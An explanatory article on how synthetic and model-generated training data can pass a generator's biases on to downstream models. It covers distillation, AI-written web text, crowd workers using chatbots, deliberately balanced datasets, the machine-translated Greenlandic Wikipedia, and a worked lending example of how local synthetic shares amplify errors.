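# How synthetic training data passes a model's biases on as ground truth

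## Background: how one model's output becomes another model's training data

Synthetic data is data that a machine-learning model produces and developers then use to train a new model or retrain the same one. It may be whole texts or images, or only the answers that a model attaches to real material. The model that produces the data is the generator (many researchers say "teacher"), and the model that trains on it is the downstream model (or "student"). Generated data costs less than human work, and human work is running short. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a projection with a median estimate that training sets will use up the public stock of human writing in 2028.

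A model that generates training data has its own errors and biases, and its output often reaches the next model with nothing to distinguish it from real-world data.

### Examples, labels and tests

A training example is one item from which a model learns. In the simplest case, it consists of an input and the answer that goes with it, called the label. For example, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, use Bias in Bios, a corpus of about 300,000 professional biographies written by humans. Each biography is an input, and the person's occupation, one of 28, is its label. To test a model, they give it a biography and two related occupations, such as nurse and physician, in random order, and check which occupation the model gives the higher probability. They use a held-out test set, meaning biographies kept out of training, because a model can do well on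 its training examples simply by memorising them.

Training itself is repeated correction. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, a formula known as the loss turns the probability of the label into a penalty, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the penalty falls. Language models learn from running text in the same way. Each token (a word or a piece of one) serves as the label for the tokens before it, and for a text $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ the usual loss is

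$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the token that came next. The formula contains the text and the model and nothing else. It has no term for who wrote the text, or for whether the text is true. If someone has labelled a physician's biography "nurse", a model that answers "physician" incurs a higher loss than a model that repeats the mistake, and training pushes it towards the mistake.

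In machine learning, "ground truth" means the answers that training and testing treat as correct. A label gets this status from its place in the dataset, no matter who or what supplied it. If a model wrote the test labels, a high score measures agreement with that model. Proskurina and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on human-written biographies even when they train on generated ones.

### Generated data that developers add on purpose

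The most direct route is distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a stronger teacher, usually to get most of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the running cost. How much the student learns from the teacher depends on the developer's access. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities trains the student to match them token by token. If the teacher gives "physician" 70% and "surgeon" 25% at some point in a sentence, the student learns both figures, and with them how unsure the teacher was. A developer who can reach the teacher only through a paid interface sees just the word it produced. That word becomes the student's only target, and the loss becomes the ordinary one above. As van Duijn and colleagues derive, distillation is then fine-tuning on the teacher's writing, with the loss computed as it would be for any other text.

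Distillation is also disputed internationally. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called the technique itself legitimate.

Developers also generate examples where real ones are scarce. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) mentions Greek, a language with comparatively little training text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese language models, describes a corpus generated for domains where Portuguese web pages are few or low in quality. Instructions paired with good answers are also scarce, because people seldom write the two down together. Self-Instruct, a technique for generating such pairs, starts with a small set of human-written instructions and repeatedly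 prompts a model for new tasks and their solutions.

Developers use synthetic text to fill gaps where real text is scarce, but a generator that learned from the same scarce text is likely to be least reliable where they need it most. Van Duijn and colleagues cite such gaps in what the generator has learned as the usual reason automatic generation fails on specialised cases, and some projects respond by having people correct the output.

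The largest volumes of synthetic data come from models rewriting existing text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data "a standard component" of language-model training. The researchers had models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, question-and-answer lists or mathematics problems, then trained new models on an even mix of rewritten and original text. An earlier project, Nemotron-CC, rewrote two trillion tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text. Its developers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for that training.

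*It's All Training* (2026) describes a set of models trained entirely on synthetic text, generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The paper attributes the models' factual precision to anchoring that text in real passages. Such anchoring limits invention, but it does less to control which facts the generator selects from an article or how it words them.

Niklaus and colleagues found a reason for developers to use small generators. They compared versions of the same generator for writing mathematics problems, and a version with one billion parameters produced better training data than one with 27 billion. The downstream models averaged 15.3 and 14.8 respectively over twelve benchmarks. Those benchmarks cover general knowledge, reading, reasoning, language understanding, mathematics and tables, but none measures slant, so the result doesn't show whether the smaller generator also passes on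 more of it.

A model can also just label real examples. The web collection FineWeb-Edu gives each page a score from 0 to 5 for educational quality, derived from the judgments of a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the rewriting experiments, pages with a 4 or 5 counted as high quality and pages with a 0 or 1 as low. Models also rank answers. The small assistant Zephyr learned from responses that strong teacher models wrote and ranked.

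Data from one of these routes can enter another. The Portuguese corpus in *Tucano 2 Cool* was built from 15 seed datasets. One was FineWeb-Edu, whose pages a model had helped to choose. Another was Cosmopedia-v2, the successor to a collection that Niklaus and colleagues class as synthetic. A text from that corpus may therefore have two or three models in its provenance, the history of what produced it and from what.

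### Generated text that arrives with the web

Model output also gets into training data unintentionally. Developers gather much of their text from the public web, largely through Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that scans the web about once a month. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have written a growing share of the text it collects.

For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took monthly samples of newly archived English pages from August 2022 to May 2025 and ran each page's longest paragraph through a commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

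That figure covers only new pages, but a crawler also collects old ones. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, the same as in the earlier study. This match is weaker support than it appears because, according to Pew, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those that do are not a random subset of the web.

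The largest count so far is much higher. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, and corrected the result for the detectors' mistakes. They measured how often the detectors flag human writing using crawls from before 2022, when hardly any page can have come from a language model, and how often they miss machine text using collections of known machine text. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or revised. The figure was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

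Pew's 10% and this 33% describe much the same kind of page one month apart. Part of the gap arises because Pew reported the raw share of pages flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for generated pages that the detectors miss. That correction can't explain the whole gap. Both teams relied mainly on the same open detector, which catches roughly 72% of fully generated English text on benchmarks outside its own training data. At that rate, if 33% of pages were generated, the detector would still flag about 24% of all pages, well above Pew's 10%.

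The teams evidently ran the detector differently, too. On pages from before ChatGPT, its false alarm rate was about 1% for Pew and 4.5% for the other team, which counted only English pages. This suggests that the second set-up was more sensitive. The second team also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The estimate probably can't be narrowed beyond a tenth to a third of English pages in a current crawl, and both teams find the share rising.

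Developers filter and weight a crawl before training on it, and the share of generated text varies widely by type of site. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov. It was 11.6% among the web's most central domains and 27.5% among the least connected. A developer who favours universities and well-linked institutions takes in much less generated text than one who uses the whole crawl. None of the three studies measured the generated share of an actual training corpus.

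Dolezal and colleagues still conclude that future models "will inevitably ingest" such text during pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from general text. They expect little effect on the later stages, where developers mostly use freshly made data. That applies only to text taken in by accident, because much of the freshly made data is deliberately synthetic, as with Self-Instruct.

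### What counts as bias

Generated data do harm only insofar as they differ from what the downstream model should get right. The target population is the set of people, texts or cases about which that model should be right, and a generator's bias is a systematic difference between its outputs and the target population. For any feature $q$ that one can measure, such as whether a text has a cheerful tone, the bias is

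$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generator}}[q] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{population}}[q],$$

the average over everything the generator would produce minus the average over the target population.

Generating more examples reduces random error but not bias. If a generator occasionally mistakes a nurse for a physician, and just as often a physician for a nurse, the errors largely cancel in the totals. The random error left in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples. A developer who replaces a thousand generated examples with a million therefore gets a more consistent estimate, but bias still skews it by the same amount.

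The definition can be applied only once the population is specified. Some occupations in the Bias in Bios dataset are far more common than others, so Proskurina and colleagues selected a subset of 27,752 biographies with equal numbers for each occupation. A generator that produced every occupation equally often would match the subset's occupation frequencies exactly but would be badly biased relative to the full corpus.

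Bias in this sense is also separate from unfairness, because calling something unfair requires a view about how people ought to be treated, and comparing averages doesn't supply one. Language models use more em dashes than people do, and Bestvater and colleagues found that on pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dash use rose from about 6 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to about 11 in the first half of 2026. If the target is human prose, a generator that overuses em dashes is biased, but this bias isn't unfair to anyone. A generator that reproduces the exact share of women among today's nurses has no bias on that point relative to today's nurses, yet an employer who screened applicants with a model that links nursing to women could treat men unfairly.

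A dataset can differ from its target population in its labels or in the cases it contains. If $x$ is a case and $y$ is its label, the population has the distribution $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. In label bias, the generator systematically mislabels some kinds of case, which distorts $p(y \mid x)$. Coverage bias distorts $p(x)$ because the generator produces some kinds of case too often and others too rarely.

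Visokay and colleagues found that the detector from the web studies wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 as machine-written, but 28.5% of pages from the same period that combined English with another language. This bias may come from page templates more than from the prose, because the false positives cluster by website. Either way, a team that used the detector's output as labels for a new detector would train it to treat a second language as a sign of machine authorship.

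Web pages written with AI offer an example of coverage bias. Dolezal and colleagues gave AI-generated and AI-assisted pages an average score of 0.70 for positive sentiment, against 0.34 for other pages, and found them 33% more similar to one another in meaning. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and the rate of false statements. A collection of such pages can therefore be too positive and contain too few unusual views even if each page is accurate. The comparison does not hold subject matter constant, so part of the difference may reflect what people ask models to write, such as advertising, but a developer who scrapes the pages gets a skewed mixture either way.

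*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes a similar narrowing in models trained on synthetic data. Their output drifts towards typical patterns and loses the variety of human writing. Over repeated rounds of training, this can end in model collapse, in which rare cases disappear and then quality declines.

A training set can mix model-generated errors, such as a wrong flag or a run of cheerful pages, with real records produced by events or people in the world, and the loss is computed the same way for all of them. Does the downstream model then learn the generator's bias as if it were a fact about the target population? If so, how could anyone detect and correct it?

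## What separates a record of the world from generated data

A nurse's biography on a hospital website and a biography that a language model writes about an imaginary nurse could match word for word. A model trained on either would learn the same thing, because the loss depends only on the words. But the two biographies have different causes. If the real nurse had become a physician, the hospital's page would be different. The generator's parameters, the prompt and a random draw determined everything in the generated biography.

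Real records differ from generated data in where they come from. The event or person that a real record describes also caused the record, through observation or measurement. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) draws the same distinction when it says that synthetic data has no "explicit 1:1 real-world referent". The paper contrasts a photograph of a person with a drawing of a face that belongs to nobody.

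The difference matters most when the data is wrong. If a clinic's thermometer reads one degree too high, an engineer can test it against a better one and subtract a degree from every reading it gave. If a clerk enters the wrong occupation for someone, an auditor can ask that person and then check the clerk's other entries. A wholly generated biography describes no real person, so an auditor has no one to ask and can trace an error only to the generator's billions of parameters. A developer can still compare a large batch of such biographies with real ones, but can't correct them one at a time.

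Many datasets combine records of the world with generated data. FineWeb-Edu contains real web pages, but their scores for educational quality come from a model rather than from readers. A developer can check those scores by asking teachers to rate some of the same pages. Generated labels on real examples are therefore easier to check than examples that a model made up entirely.

### The information argument

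A generator that learned about nurses from a set of documents can't hold more information about nurses than those documents did. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) make this intuition precise in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* using mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. It is zero if the two are unrelated.

Let $X$ be the facts about the world, $D$ the generator's training data, $Z$ the generator's parameters after training, and $G$ its output.

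1. The world shapes the training data. Because $D$ is a finite sample, it carries only a limited amount of information about the world, $I(X;D)$.
2. Training turns $D$ into $Z$. It also uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the examples, but those have nothing to do with $X$. For someone who already has $D$, the parameters therefore hold no further information about the world: $I(X;Z \mid D) = 0$.
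3. Someone who studies both $D$ and $Z$ learns the same total about $X$ in either order. Starting with the training data, they gain $I(X;D)$ and then, by step 2, nothing more from the parameters. Starting with the parameters, they gain $I(X;Z)$ and then whatever the training data still adds, which can't be negative. The difference is therefore

$$I(X;D) - I(X;Z) = I(X;D \mid Z) \ge 0,$$

so the parameters hold at most as much information about the world as the training data did.

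4. The generator's output depends on its parameters and on more random numbers, so the same reasoning applies again:

$$I(X;G) \le I(X;Z) \le I(X;D).$$

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. A downstream model that trains on $G$ alone is subject to the same limit.

Suppose a survey of 100 nurses finds 83 women, and a developer builds a generator that reproduces this share and draws a million nurses from it. Anyone who treats the million as real people will calculate a margin of error of about 0.07 percentage points. The survey supports a margin of only about 7 points, and no more nurses have been surveyed since. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) reports the same limit in experiments where, as the number of generated samples grew, the error stopped falling at a level set by the generator's bias and its limited training data. Generated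 samples can still be useful there, because a trained generator smooths out some of the noise in a small real sample, though it also introduces some bias.

Li and colleagues repeatedly retrained an AI judge on its own verdicts, without any outside correction. Although the answers it judged stayed the same, it accepted fewer of them in each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them. They report this from ongoing work and give no figures.

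The inequality limits the information in generated data to what the generator's training data contained, which may be far more than the downstream developer has. A student model can still learn a great deal that is true from a teacher trained on trillions of words.

Data can be biased without losing information. A thermometer that always reads one degree too high carries as much information about temperature as a perfect one, because anyone who knows the offset can subtract it. Similarly, a generator's output could be badly slanted and still contain nearly all the information in its training data. But correcting the slant takes knowledge from outside the generated data, just as finding the thermometer's offset takes a second thermometer.

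Mutual information also doesn't account for the computation needed to draw conclusions from data. Every theorem in geometry follows from the axioms, so a collection of proofs adds no information in this technical sense for someone who has the axioms, though it can still teach them a great deal. Whitney and Norman cite the example of Google's AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve olympiad problems entirely from 100 million synthetic proofs. Generated data can make a model better at working out what follows from facts it already has. But the proportion of men among nurses doesn't follow from any axioms, so finding it requires counting nurses.

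### What prompts, seed examples and checkers add

Developers seldom train on raw output from a closed loop. They write prompts, supply real documents, throw away poor results and run automatic checks, and all of these can bring in information that the generator lacked. This is the main objection to the argument, and Li and colleagues build it into their own account. If $S$ is a signal from outside, such as a set of test results, the ceiling becomes

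$$I(X;D,S) = I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D).$$

It rises by the amount of information $S$ carries about the world that the training data lacked. Synthetic data from many pipelines can therefore contain something new. The remaining question is which parts of the data this new information affects.

If a developer reads in a labour survey that 12% of nurses are men and asks a generator for biographies in that proportion, the survey's finding enters the dataset. The generator still determines how the male nurses describe their work. A request for just "a nurse's biography" would add no information about nurses. A seed document contributes its facts, while the generator supplies the wording. An editor who discards implausible biographies adds their own knowledge of nursing and any prejudices about it.

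Automatic checkers make the best case for the objection. A unit test runs a piece of code on inputs for which the right result is known, and a proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof. In the simplest arrangement, the generator proposes many answers $y$ to a problem $x$, the check $a$ returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and only the passes go into the training set. The accepted answers then have the distribution

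$$\pi_{\text{accepted}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, a(x,y),$$

where $\pi$ is the generator's own distribution. The verdict of a unit test is itself a real record, because it reports what happened when a computer ran the code. Each pass or fail carries at most one bit, but over many answers this adds up, and Li and colleagues attribute major advances in mathematics and programming to such checks.

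However, the check catches only the kinds of errors it tests for, so a word problem in which every nurse is "she" and every surgeon is "he" will pass as long as the arithmetic is right. The formula also shows that filtering can't add what the generator never produces, because zero times anything is zero. Filtering can also narrow the data's coverage. If a generator makes more mistakes on problems set in unfamiliar places, the filter will remove a larger share of those problems than of the others.

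A model can learn a generator's habits from training data even when the labels are correct. Li and colleagues trained a judge on right and wrong solutions, but took all the right ones from a model family that writes at length and all the wrong ones from a terser family. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training score kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stalled, and its written reasoning still looked like careful checking. Accuracy rose again after the researchers mixed the sources so that length no longer correlated with correctness.

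A checker can also be wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a model that retrains again and again on checked data, using linear regression as a simple test case. Filtering helps at first by reducing random error, but in the long run the model converges on whatever the checker "knows", so a biased checker pulls it away from the truth. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) considers an ideal checker, which accepts a generated answer $\tilde y$ for a case $\tilde x$ if

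$$|\tilde y - \tilde x^{\top}\beta^*| \le \delta,$$

where $\beta^*$ stands for the true coefficients and $\delta$ for the tolerance. The choice of tolerance affects how many answers survive and which kinds of case they represent. A developer who really had $\beta^*$ would hardly need a model to estimate it, so practical checkers fall short of this ideal to some degree.

Many of these slants have no good checker. For example, there is no equivalent of a compiler for testing whether a biography portrays nursing fairly. Li and colleagues name open-ended writing, subtle safety judgements and creative work as areas where developers must rely on AI judges or human scoring guides. Checkers and seed examples do add information about the world to generated data, but that information comes from real records or people's knowledge, and it improves only the features it relates to.

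### Biased officials and physics simulations

If police in a district stop members of one minority far more often than anyone else, their arrest register is still a real record, because actual arrests caused its entries. It may list every arrest, but it is a biased guide to who committed crimes. Whitney and Norman describe this problem in models that predict reoffending, where race makes people more likely to face discrimination and is then used as a predictor against them.

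A real record, such as an arrest register, can be more biased than a generated one, so provenance alone doesn't establish quality. But a historian can investigate the register, since it contains names and dates, and can compare it with court files or a neighbouring district's register. A generator trained on the register would reproduce its bias in arrest reports that name invented officers or none.

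A physics simulation that calculates a satellite's path from the law of gravity produces positions that nobody has observed, so its output is generated data. That output may still be more accurate than a telescope's measurements, and an engineer can trace an error in it to a particular equation or constant, so traceable errors are not unique to real records. The simulation deserves trust because people have tested its equations against a long history of measurements and because anyone can read its assumptions. A language model's parameters do not provide a similar list of assumptions.

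Other simulations have a much weaker basis in reality. Whitney and Norman mention financial data from simulated agents, some of which are programmed to launder money. They consider inferences from this data to the real world "difficult at best" because the output depends so heavily on the design. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) similarly notes that simulation relies on assumptions about the ground truth even more than other ways of filling gaps do. If those assumptions are wrong, simulating more transactions will not correct them.

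### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Crowd workers are paid to do small online tasks, such as labelling posts or answering surveys, on platforms like Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Researchers buy their answers as records of human judgement. If a worker secretly pastes in a chatbot's answer, the dataset records a real submission but not a human judgement, and its documentation still attributes the answer to a person.

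*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model when summarising scientific abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), put the share on Prolific at around 30%. The estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when workers were asked not to use language models and shown the abstract as an image they couldn't copy. Asking workers afterwards was of limited use, since only 11 of the 31 who had left near-certain signs of using a model, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's interface, admitted it.

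The summarising task was unusually tempting to hand to a chatbot, since it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) used a more typical survey, about drones and privacy, with 250 people in July and August 2025. It flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. On the same five-minute survey, these criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

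The Mechanical Turk figure is high enough to doubt, and the researchers couldn't independently confirm who had used a chatbot. Careless participants may have ticked "yes" to the question about AI at random, as the researchers note, but this can't explain much of the figure, because the results imply that 41 of the 49 participants were flagged and that the copying and pasting rules alone caught 39 of them. A better reason for caution is that about 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did. This may point to coordinated accounts, in which case the result describes the state of one platform more than the habits of crowd workers in general.

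Countermeasures also had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked a Prolific group not to use AI, they flagged nobody in it, but a fall from four people to none could easily be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

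A chatbot's answer may well be better than a worker's. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared the two on 6,183 tweets and news articles and found that ChatGPT's labels were about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. In the Prolific study, summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others, but they were also much more alike.

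Whether the substitution does harm therefore depends on what the developer wants to measure. A more accurate label helps a developer who wants to know what a tweet is about, but a substituted answer is a false record of what people think, however sensible it sounds. In the drone survey, 29.6% of the unflagged participants wanted operators to delete their data, compared with only 11.1% of the flagged ones. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other participants did. A model trained on these answers would misrepresent the public's choice of dinner guests and, more seriously, its views on privacy.

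Some researchers keep suspected chatbot answers in their datasets. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of these, 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 38 of them to train machine-learning models. Among the 100, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers without any special treatment, and another 12 kept them with a label. The other 56 researchers had noticed no chatbot use, so they had nothing to label. Some of them probably missed it, because the most experienced researchers reported chatbot use more often than those with a year or two of experience.

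### Datasets balanced by design

Developers sometimes depart from the facts on purpose. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* describes a hypothetical case in which Amazon generates résumés that represent women better, to counter bias in its hiring algorithm. Similarly, a developer might generate nurses' biographies with equal numbers of men and women. Far fewer than half of nurses are men, so the dataset would misrepresent the profession, but it may be a good choice for training a model that should recognise male nurses as reliably as female ones. Problems start when somebody later mistakes the dataset for a sample of real nurses, which is easy to do if its documentation is missing.

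Adding generated data can make a dataset more faithful to the world. If a company's old files contain a smaller share of qualified women than the actual applicant pool, well-chosen synthetic résumés could correct the proportion. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* points out that the result may be more or less faithful than the collected data, depending on how representative that data was and whether the developer's assumptions hold.

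A synthetic dataset can contain equal numbers of men and women and still lack variety within each group. Whitney and Norman use the term "diversity-washing" for synthetic data that answers a valid criticism about representation only superficially. One of them had used a face generator from the company Synthesis AI to evaluate facial recognition. With race set to random, the software returned equal numbers of men and women. The faces looked varied at first glance, but most were white because the software lacked variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

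Another example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a dataset of 100,000 artificial people derived from 511 scans of real heads. Only 30 of those scans were of Black men, and several other groups had fewer still. The software can vary the hair, expression and clothing any number of times, but the facial structure of every Black man in the dataset comes from those 30 scans. Generating more images can't compensate for the missing scans. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) adds a formal result on why synthetic examples of a minority can't establish their own validity.

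Even a dataset that is fair by a strict measure may not produce a fair model. Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, tested TabFairGAN, a generator of tables whose training includes a penalty for unfair output. They measured demographic parity, the gap between groups in how often people receive the positive outcome:

$$\Delta = \left|P(\hat y = 1 \mid \text{group A}) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid \text{group B})\right|.$$

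The generated data had a small gap, but a classifier trained on it could show a large gap in its predictions on real data. This held across the range of penalties except at the extremes, where the penalty was either too weak to make the data fair or so strong that the model gave nearly everyone the most common outcome.

Suppose that in a generated dataset of job applicants, men and women are hired equally often and have equally many career gaps. A classifier trained on this data may learn to reject people with gaps, which affects both groups alike in the generated data. Among real applicants, more women than men have taken time off to raise children, so the same rule rejects more women. The dataset was balanced on hiring, but it misrepresented career gaps, a feature the classifier used.

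### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Text written by one of the roughly 60,000 speakers of Greenlandic is a real record of the language. A machine translation of an English article into Greenlandic may carry over true facts about, say, Canadian geography, but its Greenlandic comes from the translation model's parameters. The page can therefore be a usable source on Canada even when it is worthless as evidence of how people write Greenlandic.

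People who did not speak Greenlandic had used machine translation to fill much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which left it with grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims. Mattia Zeba, a researcher on minority rights, describes this in Eurac Research's *Greenland*, summarising a September 2025 report by MIT Technology Review. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders.

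On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Its decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, states that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and that most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-generated text had come first from experimental Greenlandic translators and more recently from tools such as Google Translate. A single active administrator with academic training in Greenlandic had been monitoring and deleting it. The committee cited the risk of harm to the language, an apparently negative attitude towards the project in Greenland and the lack of real users.

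For a language with little text online, Wikipedia can be one of the largest collections available to developers. Zeba describes the danger as a "doom loop". Poor machine translators fill the web with poor Greenlandic, developers collect it to train new translators, and the new translators make the same mistakes. Each step is plausible, and the committee confirmed that machine translations reached the site. But Zeba does not report how much of that text entered any particular model's training data, or how much worse the model became. The case is therefore good evidence that the available text was contaminated, but weaker evidence that this harmed later models.

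Other Wikipedia editions have the same problem as the Greenlandic one. Wikipedia has more than 340 active language editions, and *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) cites earlier findings that some of the smaller ones contain machine-translated text that native speakers can't understand. Having speakers assess every edition would cost too much, so the researchers applied automatic filters and trained models on what remained. Performance often stayed the same and sometimes improved, which suggests that developers can remove a lot of bad text with little loss in performance. But filtering can't help much when an edition has hardly any native writing to keep.

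New text in a language has to come from its speakers. The committee allowed any remaining Greenlandic articles to move to the Wikimedia Incubator, where language editions develop until they are ready for their own site. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes how the edition in Nawat, a language spoken mainly in El Salvador, spent 16 years in the Incubator, much of that time dormant, until a group revived it by organising and training contributors. It became an official Wikipedia in January 2026. Closing the Greenlandic edition prevents new machine translations from appearing there, but it doesn't remove the old ones from copies that developers have already downloaded.

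## How a downstream model copies its generator's bias

A model trained on a mixture of real and generated records learns a weighted average of the two. For each kind of case, the weight on the generator's answers is the fraction of examples of that kind that the generator produced. This fraction can be far higher than the generated share of the whole dataset, so a modest amount of generated data can determine what a model learns about a small group.

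### The weighted average

Take one kind of case, such as loan applicants from a particular town, with a yes-or-no label for whether they repaid. Suppose a fraction $m$ of the training examples of this kind have the label "yes", and the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$. Its average log loss on these examples, the usual training penalty, is

$$L(q) = -m\log q - (1-m)\log(1-q).$$

As $q$ changes, the loss changes at the rate

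$$L'(q) = \frac{q-m}{q(1-q)},$$

which is negative when $q$ is below $m$ and positive when it is above. The loss is therefore lowest at exactly $q = m$. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for making predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, gives the example of a case that belongs to one class 80% of the time and to another 20% of the time. Only a prediction of exactly 80% and 20% minimises the expected log loss.

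Developers normally want this property, because it makes a model's probabilities match the world whenever its training data does. With mixed data, though, $m$ is no longer the real rate. Let $p(x)$ be the real rate of "yes" among cases of kind $x$, $g(x)$ the generator's rate, and $s(x)$ the local generated share. Counting the labels gives

$$m(x) = (1-s(x))\,p(x) + s(x)\,g(x),$$

and subtracting the real rate leaves the error that the model learns:

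$$m(x) - p(x) = s(x)\,\bigl(g(x)-p(x)\bigr).$$

The downstream model learns the generator's error in proportion to the synthetic share of the training data for similar inputs. Longer training doesn't remove the error, because a model that reproduces it in that proportion already has the lowest possible loss on the mixed data.

The local share in turn depends on which cases the generator produces. If $\lambda$ is the generated share of the whole dataset, and cases of kind $x$ have frequency $c_g(x)$ in the generated data and $c_r(x)$ in the real data, then

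$$s(x) = \frac{\lambda\,c_g(x)}{\lambda\,c_g(x) + (1-\lambda)\,c_r(x)}.$$

If a generator produces one kind of case too often, its answers on those cases get extra weight in the downstream model's training, whether they are good or bad.

If a model labels every example in a dataset, the local share is 100% everywhere and the downstream model learns $g(x)$ itself. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations as labellers. All 19 gave less favourable labels to text in African American English than to text in Standard American English. A classifier trained on such labels would learn the less favourable ones as correct answers.

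The same average applies to each next word a language model predicts. Suppose men make up 12% of the nurses in human-written biographies but only 4% of those in generated ones. In an even mix of the two, 8% of the nurses are men, and a model trained on that mix will write about 8% of its nurses as men.

All of this assumes that the model has enough flexibility and data to fit each kind of case separately. Real models use the same parameters for many kinds of case, so an error about one can spread to others, and a small model may rely on crude cues. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that many student models in distillation relied more than their teachers on spurious correlations, which are patterns that happen to predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with it.

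The learned bias can therefore exceed the weighted average. Proskurina and colleagues trained a small model on biographies that it had largely written itself, and after one round their measure of its gender gap on real biographies rose from 13.2 to about 16. If the learned bias had matched the weighted average, the gap would not have changed.

### A lending example

A lender has 9,000 real loan records from group A and 200 from group B. In both groups, 80% of borrowers repaid. To make up for the thin data on B, the lender adds 800 generated records of B borrowers, only 60% of whom repaid. For simplicity, the model's only input is the applicant's group.

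| | Real records | Generated records | Generated share | Real repayment rate | Rate in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 0 | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Group B | 200 | 800 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Both groups | 9,200 | 800 | 8% | 80% | 78.4% |

Of the 1,000 records for B, 160 real ones and 480 generated ones show a repaid loan, so the model learns a repayment rate of 64%, which is 16 percentage points too low. That is ten times the 1.6-point error someone would expect if they knew only that 8% of the dataset was generated and that the generator's rate was 20 points too low.

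The lender approves any applicant whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 75%. Everyone in A gets a loan and nobody in B does, although the two groups repay equally often. The generator was off by 20 points and the model by 16, but the approval rates differ by 100 points. The equal-opportunity gap, which is the difference between the groups' approval rates among people who would repay, is also 100 points, the largest possible.

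Far fewer generated records would have had the same effect. B's learned rate falls below the 75% cut-off once the local share passes a quarter, which takes only 67 generated records (0.7% of the dataset) alongside the 200 real ones. The same generator would have to contribute more than 3,000 records to push A below the cut-off.

A cut-off can also make an error harmless. If the lender approved everyone with a predicted chance of at least 60%, all of B's applicants would get loans despite the mistaken rate. The error's effect on decisions depends on how many people score close enough to the cut-off for the error to move them across it.

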